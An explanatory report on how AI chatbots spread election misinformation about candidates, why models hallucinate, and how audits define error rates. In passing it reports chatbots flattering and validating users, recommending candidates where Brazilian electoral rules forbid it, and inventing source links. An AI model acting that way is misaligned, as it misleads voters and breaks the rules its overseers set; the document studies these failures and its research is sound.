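Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, describes two of the results. A guide for a resident of Wyoming presented local politicians running in municipal elections as candidates for federal seats. ChatGPT's guide for a resident of Missouri included a US Senate race, although neither of the state's seats was up for election. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Are Making Up US Election Races* (2026) also mentions fictional races and misidentified candidates among the Post's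 findings.

According to the text of Wilkins' article, chatbots in the test failed to find the congressional district for an exact address in 48% of cases. The article also carries the line "A nearly 48-percent error rate", which is easy to misread as the share of addresses given the wrong district. When the chatbots did name a district, they got it wrong 22% of the time. If 22% is a share of the answers that named one, then out of every 100 addresses the chatbots gave no district for 48, the right one for about 41 and the wrong one for about 11.

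Leaving out a voter's congressional district is a nuisance but not a false statement, and a voter who notices can look it up. Giving the wrong district is much worse, because each district elects one member of the House of Representatives and a guide for the wrong one will describe the wrong candidates. Everything the guide says about their careers and policies may be accurate, but it falsely presents them as the reader's candidates. A tester who checked only the biographies would miss this error.

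The harm falls mostly on the voter, who spends time on people who aren't on the ballot and learns nothing about those who are. The actual candidates also lose a chance to win that voter over. Voters can discover the error when they see the ballot, which lists the candidates in each contest. Someone voting by post can then research the right names, but someone already in a polling booth has little time to do so.

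Much of the false information in the guides came from other AI-generated websites. Wilkins writes that errors "usually" came from such sites, while Tech Times UK more cautiously attributes the problem to "some chatbots".

### Ballot status and eligibility

Joe Biden withdrew from the US presidential race on 21 July 2024 and endorsed Vice-President Kamala Harris. Soon afterwards, Grok began to answer falsely that the ballot deadline had passed in nine states, including Michigan, Pennsylvania and Minnesota, which implied that Harris could no longer get on the ballot there. In all nine states, parties still had time to name their candidates.

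Only paying subscribers to X could use Grok at the time, but users posted its answer on X, where it reached a far larger audience. Grok repeated the claim for about ten days. On 5 August the chief election officials of Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington wrote an open letter to Musk. They asked for immediate changes to Grok and suggested that it send people with election questions to CanIVote.org, a nonpartisan site run by state election officials, as ChatGPT already did.

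Later that month xAI changed Grok to direct users who asked about the election to Vote.gov, a federal government site, before answering. The officials welcomed the change. Vote.gov is a reliable place to check registration and voting rules, but it doesn't answer most questions about particular candidates.

A false claim about ballot status can cost a candidate support even if it doesn't criticize them. Someone who prefers Harris but believes she can't appear on the ballot has a reason to choose another candidate, stay at home or stop donating. Grok made its error more than three months before election day, before Democrats had formally nominated anyone, so officials had time to contradict it. A similar false claim about a write-in candidate for sheriff in the last week of October might go uncorrected.

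The opposite error presents a barred politician as free to run. Meta AI's denial of Bolsonaro's conviction comes close to this, since a voter might infer that he could run. Citizen Digital's *Chatbots at the ballot box* notes that Brazil's electoral court had barred him over false claims about the voting system. Such an error may lead supporters to wait for a candidate who cannot run, or to suspect fraud when the candidate's name is missing from the ballot.

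In ITS Rio's March round, Perplexity, a chatbot that specialises in searching the web, denied that Brazil would hold a presidential election in 2026, which in effect removed every candidate from the race. Most Brazilians would have known that this was wrong. Perplexity showed sources in 92% of its answers but had the highest hallucination rate of the systems tested, at 15%. That combination matters more for false claims that readers can't dismiss so easily.

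ITS Rio uses "hallucination" rather broadly. It counted an answer in which Meta AI reported finding no specific information about presidential candidates "for this year" in its latest sources, treating this as a failure to recognise that 2026 was the current year. That may be right, but the answer contained no false claim about the candidates and could equally be an accurate report of a poor search. ITS Rio repeated the exercise in May, about two months after new rules from the electoral court took effect.

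### Positions and quotations

Wrong claims about policy are harder to count than wrong names, because a politician's position may be vague or have changed. The best answers to check chatbots against come from the politicians themselves. Before the German federal election of February 2025, researchers in Germany used the Wahl-O-Mat, a website where parties declare whether they agree with each of 38 policy statements. They compared those declarations with the positions that two AI voting-advice tools attributed to the same parties. One tool differed from the parties' declarations in about a quarter of cases, and the other in more than half.

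Some of those departures may come from ambiguous manifestos rather than error. But a tool that gets a party's position wrong half the time is nearly useless for comparing parties. These tools were also built specifically to inform voters, so their users had more reason than most to trust them.

When a chatbot misstates a candidate's position, a voter who relies on it may support someone with the opposite view. The error can hurt or help the candidate. If a chatbot says a senator supports a popular plan to cut drug prices when the senator opposes it, the senator has little reason to complain, and a rival who does support the plan loses an advantage. People falsely accused of misconduct nearly always have a reason to object, so public complaints are likely to over-represent invented scandals and under-represent flattering errors.

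Chatbots also rely on claims about positions when they recommend parties or candidates. In the BBC Wales test, some chatbots at first declined to say whom the fictional voters should support, but all eventually did. For one floating voter, ChatGPT suggested Labour or Plaid Cymru, and Grok suggested Reform UK, the right-wing party led by Nigel Farage. In Ekō's test, Grok told the conservative profile that voting for President Lula made no sense and suggested Flávio Bolsonaro, then recommended Lula to the progressive profile. Brazil's electoral court forbids chatbots from recommending candidates, even on request.

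Two chatbots can recommend different parties to the same voter without either misstating a fact, since they may weight the voter's priorities differently. To find errors, a tester would have to check the reasons given for each recommendation against the parties' programmes.

A false quotation does similar damage but is easier to check if the speech was recorded. During a Scottish by-election in 2025, a Reform UK advertisement distorted remarks by Anas Sarwar, the leader of Scottish Labour, to suggest that he planned to favour the Pakistani community. Robinson puts its audience at an estimated half a million Facebook and Instagram users. People, not a chatbot, made the advertisement, but it shows why misquotation matters. Anyone could compare it with the original video, which contradicted it. A voter who reads a misquotation in a chatbot's answer may not know that a video exists.

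False biographies are closely related. In 2025 Amazon withdrew a series of apparently AI-generated books about senior Scottish politicians. One described John Swinney, the first minister, as a half-Polish teacher from Akron, Ohio. He comes from Edinburgh and has never taught in a school. If a voter asked a chatbot who Swinney was and got the same biography, the error would harm Swinney less than an invented scandal would. But a false foreign birthplace can matter a good deal in countries where birthplace affects who may hold office.

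### Omitted candidates

Leaving out a candidate makes an answer false only if the answer presents its list as complete. "The candidates are Smith and Jones" is false if Patel is also standing, while "the candidates include Smith and Jones" is true. Voters may not notice the difference, and both wordings put Patel at a disadvantage. Chatbots in the BBC Wales test left out real candidates, and States United found ChatGPT's and Google's answers to common voter questions incomplete and inconsistent even as their accuracy improved.

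A short answer can't adequately describe all 61 candidates in California's primary for governor, so a chatbot has to choose which ones to mention. It can do so honestly by giving the total and linking to the official list. If it lists only five without saying there are more, a reader who doesn't know about the others will think those five are the whole field.

Uneven attention is a weaker form of omission. Peec AI, which analyses how often AI answers mention brands and people, ran 5,000 neutral prompts about British politics. By Robinson's account, Reform UK appeared in 88% of the Google AI Overviews tested, and ChatGPT mentioned Labour's Keir Starmer in only 11% of relevant answers. Farage received more mentions than Starmer. These figures don't measure errors, because there is no correct number of times to mention a politician, and an answer about immigration policy might reasonably mention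 some parties more than others. They would be evidence of error if the prompts had asked for a full list of parties or leaders and the answers had left some out.

Omission usually hurts low-profile candidates most, because they have no other cheap way to reach voters. They will also find it hard to detect. Politicians can check for false stories about themselves by asking a chatbot about their own names, but that won't reveal an omission, since the chatbot may describe them well once given their names. They would have to ask as a voter does, without naming anybody, and repeat the question several times to see whether they appear.

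## Why models make these errors

Little has been written about low-profile candidates, so chatbots easily leave them out or make false statements about them. A senator's party appears in thousands of training documents, while a county commission candidate's previous job may appear in one or none.

### Facts that appear once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derives a minimum rate for such errors in base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained to be chatbots. Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to questions and answers. Roughly, if 20% of the training examples about arbitrary facts concern a fact that appears only once, a calibrated base model will get at least about 20% of arbitrary facts wrong.

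A fact is arbitrary if nothing else in the training data helps to predict it, as with a candidate's birthday. The sum of two numbers isn't arbitrary because it follows a rule. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Base models tend to be calibrated because the usual training method rewards accurate probabilities.

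The argument relies on a method, dating back to Alan Turing, for estimating what a sample has missed. Suppose a naturalist catches 10,000 beetles, and 2,000 of them belong to species caught only once. About 20% of the next beetles will probably belong to species not yet in the collection. In the same way, if 20% of the statements about candidates in the training data concern facts that appear only once, about 20% of further statements would concern facts absent from that data. A calibrated model makes statements about unfamiliar facts roughly as often as real text does. But it can only guess at them, and far more of the possible guesses are wrong than right, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

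The facts that appear once in the training data therefore only help estimate how much is missing from it. A model could remember all of these single-appearance facts correctly and still make errors at this rate.

Suppose the training data contain 10,000 statements of facts about candidates, and 2,000 of those facts appear only once. Those 2,000 make up 20% of the statements, so a base model would answer about 20% of similar questions falsely. The total includes repeats. If there were 10,000 different facts, with 2,000 appearing once and 8,000 appearing five times each, the data would contain 42,000 statements and the rate would fall to 4.8%. This estimate also assumes that people ask about politicians in the same proportions as the training text covers them. The rate would presumably be higher for questions about school-board candidates alone.

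The 20% is an estimate and not a guarantee. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − d

where N is the number of training examples, s is the number of facts seen once divided by N, m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and d measures how badly calibrated the model is. When N is 10,000, the third term is 0.90. Subtracting that from 0.20 gives a negative number, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With 100 million examples and the same share of facts seen once, the third term shrinks to about 0.015, and the guaranteed error rate is about 18.5% before the other two deductions. Kalai and Vempala's earlier version, which has no questions in it, subtracts only 0.07 at 10,000 examples and so leaves at most 13%.

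The second term limits which facts the theorem covers. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the deduction is about half a percentage point. If a candidate must be either a Democrat or a Republican, there is only one wrong answer, so the deduction is 200 percentage points and the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem is therefore most useful for details such as dates, employers and places of birth.

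The proof also assumes that the training data contain no falsehoods, and Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when the data do contain them. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up to the theorem, notes that a "fact" in Kalai and Vempala's framework is a statement in the body of text the model learns from. It gives the example of a model trained on Wikipedia, which hallucinates only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. A lie about a governor that many websites repeat would count as a fact in this sense, so the theorem does not explain why models repeat such lies.

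Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a base model to err on facts that appear more than once in its training data. Most errors about famous politicians involve such facts, so they must have other causes, such as a model too small to store everything it was trained on.

### Abstaining and looking things up

A finished chatbot does not have to give false answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would be a poor model of human writing, but it would never hallucinate. In the example above, a chatbot that declined whenever it lacked the fact would leave about 2,000 questions unanswered and get none of them wrong. A real model cannot detect missing facts that reliably, so it would also decline some questions it could have answered and guess at some it should have declined.

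Companies have had little incentive to train models to abstain. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. On those nine, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Tests could deduct points for wrong answers, so that a model scores highest by answering only when its confidence is above a stated level.

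Web search also helps by letting the model read a fact instead of recalling it. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for a model to contradict a document it has been given, because it could check its answer against the document. If a search found correct pages for 1,500 of the 2,000 missing facts, the chatbot would have to guess or decline to answer on only the other 500. Those would probably concern the most obscure candidates, because a search can't find facts that nobody has published.

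### Outdated knowledge

Outdated knowledge is a separate cause of error, which Kalai and Vempala leave out by assuming a world that doesn't change. When a long-serving governor retires, thousands of old pages still call them governor and only a few recent ones report the change. Outdated knowledge explains why chatbots list defeated or dead candidates and present former party leaders and dropped policies as current.

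Recent products still have this problem. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. It found that the models sometimes presented old information as current or failed to recognise that a policy or figure had changed. In a separate Full Fact trial, Grok claimed that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. He had taken office in January 2026, so Grok was probably relying on old training data, though a bad search could have caused the same error.

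### Mixed-up people and false premises

A model learns about people from the words around their names, and a sentence about Mary Jones often doesn't show which Mary Jones it describes. If one is a school-board candidate with two pages about her and another is a convicted fraudster with two hundred, the model may attribute the conviction to the candidate. A search for the name alone can also return pages about both women.

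Models can also confuse people who appear in the same stories. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's Bing chatbot accused a court reporter of the crimes he had covered, presumably because his name appeared beside them in many articles. A politician who campaigns against corruption may face a similar risk. Such mix-ups can explain some false biographies and false allegations of misconduct, but an auditor would have to find the other person to distinguish a mix-up from a pure invention.

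False premises cause errors in a different way. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". No true continuation exists, but writers rarely start such a sentence and then admit they have no idea, so the most likely continuation is a list of names. Asking a chatbot which scandals surround a blameless candidate has a similar effect.

Later training can teach a model to challenge a question's false premise, but it may also teach the model to please the user. A study in *Science*, quoted in Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* (2026), found that 11 leading models "overwhelmingly" tended to agree with, flatter or validate users. That study concerned social situations, so the tendency may be weaker for political facts. Accepting false premises mainly explains why models invent misconduct.

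### From an address to a district

Finding a voter's district should be easier than finding an obscure fact, because ordinary software can convert the address into a point on a map and check which boundary surrounds it. A chatbot without such a tool has to rely on text that mentions the street, city or postal code, and a single city or postal code may span several districts. Older text is also misleading where a state has redrawn its map, as several did before the 2026 midterms.

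Kalai and colleagues describe a comparable failure in counting letters. In ten trials, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. A related model, R1, counted reliably because it spelled the word out first. The question contained the information V3 needed, but V3 lacked a good method for using it. Chatbots could probably avoid most of the wrong districts that the Washington Post found in their ballot guides by looking up district boundaries.

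A model may also fail to account for location. Full Fact tested models on 22 questions and found that several gave the rules of one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A voter in Wales could get an answer that is correct only for England.

### Errors that come from web search

Web search doesn't always correct a model's outdated knowledge, because it can return an outdated page, such as a list of candidates from before the filing deadline. It can also return partisan material. In September 2026 NewsGuard, an organisation that assesses news sites, published an audit of "pink slime" sites, partisan websites posing as independent local news. Its analysts asked seven chatbots 168 questions based on recent stories from 12 such sites. The chatbots cited pink slime sites in 48.2% of responses, and only one response mentioned that the source was partisan, according to results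 quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026). ChatGPT cited them most often, in 70.8% of its responses, and Grok least often, in 29.2%.

NewsGuard chose topics that the sites had covered, so the rate for all election questions is probably much lower. However, chatbots may find few other pages about local races. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes a test in which the US broadcaster NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and said he had the "Most detailed published affordability plan". Its source was the Kalamazoo Beacon, a supposed news outlet that had published 16 stories, all about McCann.

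The Beacon belongs to a network of 37 sites whose operators NPR could not identify. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those in the test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). Huo notes that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so a chatbot can search the web without promoting them.

Neither test measured how often the answers were false. A site built to promote McCann may describe his plan accurately but leave out his opponents' plans. The Russian "Pravda" network is a clearer case of deliberate misuse. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), NewsGuard describes the network as an effort to spread falsehoods that influences chatbots' answers more than it persuades readers directly.

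Many false pages are written for human readers, but a chatbot's web search can still pick them up. Full Fact found Facebook pages, mostly run from Vietnam, that posted fake AI images and bogus stories about British politicians. Over 100 of the posts drew more than 380,000 reactions. AI-generated falsehoods make up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks, according to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026). In the Washington Post's test, AI-generated websites supplied much of the false information.

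A citation may not support the answer even if the answer is right. Just Facts, a US research group, asked each of four chatbots 100 multiple-choice questions about public policy and requested sources. Issues & Insights reports that 326 of the 400 answers were correct, but only 46% of the 419 sources existed and were valid. Of the rest, 77 did not answer the question and 15 stated the opposite of the chatbot's answer. Another 86 were web addresses that had apparently never existed, which suggests the chatbots generated some of them from memory.

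Chatbots can make errors even when summarising reliable sources. The BBC and 22 other public media organisations gave chatbots access to their own journalism and asked them about specific stories. About 45% of the responses contained errors, according to TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong*.

Search can also make a chatbot more willing to answer. NewsGuard tested chatbots on controversial news topics in August 2024 and again a year later, when they had live access to the web. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that refusals fell from 31% to zero, while responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the share of responses with false claims rose from about 26% to 35%, so fewer refusals may account for roughly half of the overall increase.

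Models can be much more accurate when they have better pages to draw on. In Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, researchers asked models to judge political claims and gave them summaries of relevant articles by PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site. The best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is close to a best case, because professional fact-checkers had already done the research, which nobody has done for most candidates for county commission.

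### Separating the model from the search

When a chatbot gives a false answer after a search, an ordinary audit often can't show whether it found bad pages or misread good ones. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, avoided this problem by choosing the evidence themselves. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash, a Chinese model, where parties stood on issues in the 2025 German and Dutch elections. Each question came with a short passage based on the party's explanation of its position, taken from an official voting-advice website.

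They then altered the passages in five ways. A panel of three other AI models graded every answer on whether it represented the evidence faithfully, avoided taking sides and expressed the right amount of certainty. The scores below are averages for the German election.

| Evidence supplied | Score |
|---|---|
| Clear passage | 97% |
| Clear passage among four distracting ones | within 1 point of 97% |
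| An opposing party's position in place of the real one | within 1 point of 97% |
| No passage about the party's position | 86% |
| Vague passage | 85% |
| Clear passage plus a conflicting one | 80% |

When given a clear passage about a party's position, the models very reliably reported its contents. They did so almost as reliably when the passage was wrong, attributing to the party a position it did not hold. A chatbot that behaves this way will correct outdated information from its training when it finds an accurate page, but it will also repeat any falsehoods in the pages it finds.

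The models differed most when the passage was missing. GPT-5.4 always declined to state a position. Claude and Qwen usually acknowledged that the passage was missing but often answered from memory anyway. Of these answers from memory, 93% of Claude's and 79% of Qwen's matched the party's real position, probably because both models' training data ended close to the elections. Peters and colleagues warn that parties keep changing their positions after the training data ends.

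The models invented more when the evidence was vague. They added unsupported claims in about a quarter of their answers and pointed out the limits of the evidence in only 61%. When passages conflicted in the German test, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often adopted the position that came first, though not in the Dutch test. Claude tended to mention both positions without fully covering either.

These percentages combine several kinds of behaviour, so a score of 80% does not mean that a fifth of the answers were false. No human checked the AI graders' verdicts, and a trivial slip counted as much as an invented policy. The test also handled vague, contradictory and irrelevant pages separately, while real searches mix them. Still, the results suggest that thin coverage harms low-profile candidates in two ways, because the model has learned little about them and the pages it finds are more likely to be vague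 or incomplete.

### False claims after a fact check

A published correction gives a chatbot a better source, but the chatbot may not find or use it. From February 2026, Full Fact asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models neutrally worded questions about false claims just before publishing its fact checks, and again afterwards. In August it reported 39 major errors from the first five months. Its list has 33 entries from before the fact checks came out and six from after, and some entries cover several models.

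Every model that had accepted a fake photograph of a damaged Ryanair window as real gave the right answer after the fact check appeared. But two Gemini models still accepted a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission, and Grok still treated an AI-generated video of a protest as real. Grok also dropped a quotation that it had wrongly attributed to Mamdani, but its revised answer included its mistake about whether he was mayor.

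Most of the questions concerned pictures and videos, which are harder for a chatbot to check than a candidate's voting record. A few errors were on questions closer to what a voter might ask. Grok, for instance, wrongly denied that Reform UK had said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales. Full Fact did not report how many answers it collected, so the 39 errors don't give an error rate.

The companies objected to the method. OpenAI said that Full Fact used the API instead of the consumer app and supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. Full Fact's corrections were online by then, so the retest doesn't show how the website would have answered before they were published. Some false stories, such as one about a council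 candidate, may never be corrected.

### Whether errors favour one side

Blackburn accused Google of bias against conservatives, and some of the evidence on sources leans in that direction. In NewsGuard's audit, chatbots cited left-leaning pink slime sites in 36.3% of responses and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, although the sample included six of each. NewsGuard's analysts suggest that the left-leaning sites may have published more often, according to Slashdot. The network that NPR investigated also promotes mostly Democrats. Both findings show that one side's promotional material reached more answers in 2026, but they do not show that the answers contained more falsehoods about the other side.

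Just Facts tested chatbots with some questions written to elicit false beliefs common on the left and others written to elicit false beliefs common on the right. ChatGPT correctly answered 75% of the questions targeting the left's false beliefs and 94% of those targeting the right's. Gemini and Claude had smaller gaps in the same direction, while Grok did better on the questions targeting the left's false beliefs (84%) than on those targeting the right's (73%). Only ChatGPT's gap was statistically significant.

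The two sets of questions may not have been equally hard, and a group that writes its own questions can unintentionally bias the result. Grok showed the opposite pattern, which is some evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation, since harder questions about the left's beliefs should have lowered its score too. But all of the questions concerned policy facts such as school spending, and a chatbot that overestimates child hunger won't necessarily invent scandals about Republicans.

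Peters and colleagues came closer to testing how models treat particular parties. When the evidence was clear, scores for the German parties ranged only from 94% to 99%. The gaps widened when evidence was missing, vague or contradictory, but they were "party-specific rather than broadly ideological". When Qwen was given no passage, it scored 28 points lower on the left-wing party Die Linke than on the others, mainly because it answered from memory more often. Scores were also low for the centre-right CDU/CSU when passages conflicted. Models toned down the language of the far-right AfD more than that of other parties, and removing the party names reduced this.

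There is firmer reason to expect a skew against obscure candidates than against a particular party, because little has been written about newcomers of any party. If one party fields more first-time candidates in a given year, chatbots may make more errors about that party without any political bias. A fair test of political bias would therefore have to compare candidates with similar amounts of coverage.

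## What an error rate measures

In January and February 2026, States United found no factual errors in chatbots' election answers. In May, the start-up Forum AI reported that four leading chatbots failed on 90% of their election answers. The results differ because the two groups asked different questions and counted different faults, not because the chatbots got much worse in the spring.

### Five properties of an answer

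An answer about a candidate can be good or bad in several respects, which auditors may count separately, together or not at all:

- *Accuracy*: every checkable statement in the answer is true.
- *Completeness*: the answer contains everything the question calls for, such as all the names on a ballot.
- *Currency*: the answer reflects the latest facts. "As of April, five people had filed" may still be true in October, but it is no longer current.
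- *Sourcing*: the cited pages exist, support the answer and come from publishers in a position to know.
- *Potential to mislead*: a voter who relied on the answer could come to believe or do something mistaken.

The errors that matter most for elections are material ones, which could change what a voter believes about a candidate, or whether or how the voter votes. A wrong middle name makes an answer inaccurate but hardly misleads anyone, whereas an account of the charges against a candidate that omits the acquittal is very misleading even if every statement in it is true.

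A chatbot's answer can match its cited source and still be wrong. On 20 October 2026, the polling firm Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had been making up survey data. A US nonprofit that was monitoring chatbots' answers on 63 close races then searched the answers it had collected for the firm's numbers. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reports that 869 answers quoted them. None cited the firm's own website, and most cited sites that collect polls, such as 270toWin. A grader who compared one of these answers with the cited page would have found a match. Before the firm's admission, even an audit's reference answer (the verified answer it grades responses against) might have included the invented figure.

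*Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) describes an early attempt to grade several of these properties separately. The three ran the test for a collaboration called the AI Democracy Projects in January 2024, when more than 40 election officials, journalists and AI experts met to test five models. Each model answered 26 questions that a voter might ask, and small teams voted on each of the 130 answers. Majorities rated 51% of the answers inaccurate, 40% harmful, 38% incomplete and 13% biased. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the lowest error rate, with 19% of its answers rated inaccurate, while Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral all exceeded 60%. All five models gave wrong instructions for registering to vote in Nevada. Mixtral also attributed a quotation about the 2020 election to Raffensperger that the testers could not trace and thought was probably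 invented.

However, the categories overlapped. The testers defined "inaccurate" as "misleading or untrue", so a true but misleading answer could count as inaccurate. They counted an answer as "incomplete" only if it failed to respond meaningfully or left out enough to mislead a reader. The 51% and States United's 0% are therefore based on different definitions as well as different generations of models.

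### Accurate but incomplete

States United's study tested ChatGPT and Google's AI in two rounds. In September and October 2025, researchers asked both systems how to register to vote and when the primary and general elections would take place in each of six states. They checked the 497 answers against official state election websites and marked an answer inaccurate if any checkable claim was wrong. The error rate was 6.9% for Google (about 15 wrong answers) and 8.2% for ChatGPT (about 23). In early 2026, they asked both systems a longer list of questions about three of the six states, now including who was running for governor, attorney general and secretary of state. They found no errors in 402 answers.

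Some of this improvement is probably real, since the second set of questions was broader and, if anything, harder. But the second round left out North Carolina, Nevada and Wisconsin, whose rules may have caused some of the earlier errors. Also, at least 79 of the 402 answers were Google responses that contained only links, and so no statements that could be false, though this does not affect ChatGPT's 0% error rate.

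ChatGPT's answers look much worse on completeness. States United marked a list of candidates incomplete if it left out anyone known to have declared. ChatGPT's lists were incomplete in 88.9% of cases for governor, 35.7% for attorney general and 28.6% for secretary of state. Google's written summaries were incomplete in 44.4% of cases for governor and 42.9% for each of the other two offices.

The 88.9% figure probably comes from only 18 lists of candidates, 16 of them incomplete, since those counts fit the breakdowns by state and by system. The rate also varied by state. It was 44.4% in Pennsylvania, but every list for governor of Arizona was incomplete, because at least nine people had declared and others were still filing. A list missing any candidate counted as incomplete, so a list with eight of Arizona's candidates failed just as a list with two did.

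States United did not count omissions as inaccuracies, because the people the chatbots named were real candidates. An auditor who counted as false any incomplete list that a chatbot presented as complete could get an error rate well above 0% from the same answers.

The 0% error rate is also poor evidence about how often chatbots invent scandals or misstate candidates' positions. None of the questions asked what a candidate had done or stood for, and an official election website would rarely settle such a question. Michael Pomante, a senior researcher at States United, said factual accuracy "isn't the only measure that matters". States United puts more weight on whether an answer sends the voter to the state's official site, which ChatGPT mentioned in 39.4% of its answers.

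### Bias and sources in the same total

Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok 3,136 questions about the news and collected 12,542 answers. According to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, a bipartisan group of experts, including former cabinet officials, economists and journalists, defined a good answer. The company then adjusted a set of AI judges until they agreed with the experts 86% of the time. The judges assessed accuracy, neutrality and choice of sources. An election answer counted towards the 90% if it contained a factual error, leaned clearly towards one party or cited a foreign state-controlled outlet.

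The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that about 36% of election answers contained a factual error. For Grok, the figure was nearly 52%. If failing on accuracy means having at least one factual error, then 54% of election answers failed even though the judges found nothing false in them.

The 90% total is hard to explain. Across all topics, almost a quarter of answers failed on neutrality and about 15% cited state-controlled media. Even if no answer had more than one fault, adding these to the 36% would give only about 75%. Election answers may have been more slanted than the rest, or Forum AI may have failed answers for citing other weak sources, such as the retailers, consultancies and other commercial sites that appeared in over 45% of all answers.

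Readers can easily mistake the 90% for an error rate. One of Forum AI's experts cited the study in their newsletter, Anchor Change, and wrote that voters were turning to chatbots to check facts and that the tools were "getting it wrong nearly every time". The study's own figure for factual errors is less than half as high.

Across all topics, ChatGPT made a factual error in about 9% of answers, Gemini in 25%, Claude in 41% and Grok in 43%. Claude had the best sources of the four on average, so an auditor who graded only citations would have ranked it first. In one error, Claude attributed two quotations about Democrats' social media strategy to Raúl Grijalva, a member of Congress who had died months earlier. Its source, NPR, had attributed them to his daughter, Adelita Grijalva. Anthropic responded to the study by asking to review the underlying data.

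### Errors that could mislead a voter

The nonprofit that found the fake polls ran a much larger audit. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports on 151,872 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search products, AI Overviews and AI Mode. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and asked about every candidate in the 63 races. The questions covered candidates' backgrounds, policies and controversies as well as voting rules and likely winners. Gardner, who founded the nonprofit, gives four different rates:

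| Questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Voting logistics | A stated fact was outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| Voting logistics | The error could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline | 5.9% |
| All | At least one clear factual error | 5.1% |
| All | A clear factual error or a misleading claim | 10.9% |

Fewer than half of the wrong answers about voting logistics could have misled anyone in a way that mattered, so the error rate overstates the danger there. Across all questions, the error rate seems to understate the danger, because more than half of the faulty answers contained a misleading claim but no clear error, and a count of errors would not include them.

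The 5.1% figure is closer to an error rate for answers about politicians than the 13.9% figure, which does not cover candidates, but it also includes the voting questions.

Error rates differed greatly between chatbots. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one in three answers, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. The other four averaged about 7%, assuming each chatbot gave a similar number of answers. Claude and Copilot together produced three quarters of the clear errors.

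NPR presented these results to the companies for its story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), the nonprofit replied that it had separately compared Claude's API and web answers and found them comparable. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

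Anthropic's objection is reasonable, but the missing safeguards would have to make a very large difference to explain an error rate of one in three. In one example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. The app's TurboVote banner might have led a voter to the right date, but it would not have corrected the answer. Wang and colleagues also found that API answers to standard test questions were, if anything, slightly more accurate than the app's, though they tested without web search. On the other hand, the nonprofit's comparison was internal. Anthropic could test its objection fairly easily by running the same prompts through its own app.

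### One answer under four sets of rules

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot who is running for governor and what the candidates have done. Citing Wikipedia, the chatbot replies, "Ana Ruiz, the state treasurer, and Tom Cole, a business owner, are running. As a state senator, Ruiz voted against the 2023 school funding bill." In fact, Ruiz voted for the bill, and a third candidate, Joan Pike, entered the race last month.

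| Audit | Probable verdict |
|---|---|
| States United | Accurate but incomplete, with no mention of the state's official site |
| Forum AI | Fails on accuracy, and therefore overall |
| Innovating for the Public Good | Clear factual error, counted in the 5.1% and 10.9% but not in the 13.9% |
| AI Democracy Projects | Inaccurate, probably incomplete and perhaps harmful |

States United would probably pass the answer on accuracy because official election websites list candidates but not votes in the legislature. The AI Democracy Projects might call it harmful because their definition covered false statements that damage a person's reputation, and many voters would think less of Ruiz for opposing school funding. But they judged accuracy by majority, so if only two members of a team of five realised that Ruiz had supported the bill, the answer would count as accurate.

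Small edits to the answer change these verdicts. Suppose the chatbot reports the vote correctly, includes Pike and adds a link to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The answer would be true and complete but would still be among Forum AI's 90%. Or suppose the answer correctly says that Ruiz missed the vote but omits that she was in hospital that day. It would pass a strict test of accuracy, but the nonprofit would probably count it as a misleading claim.

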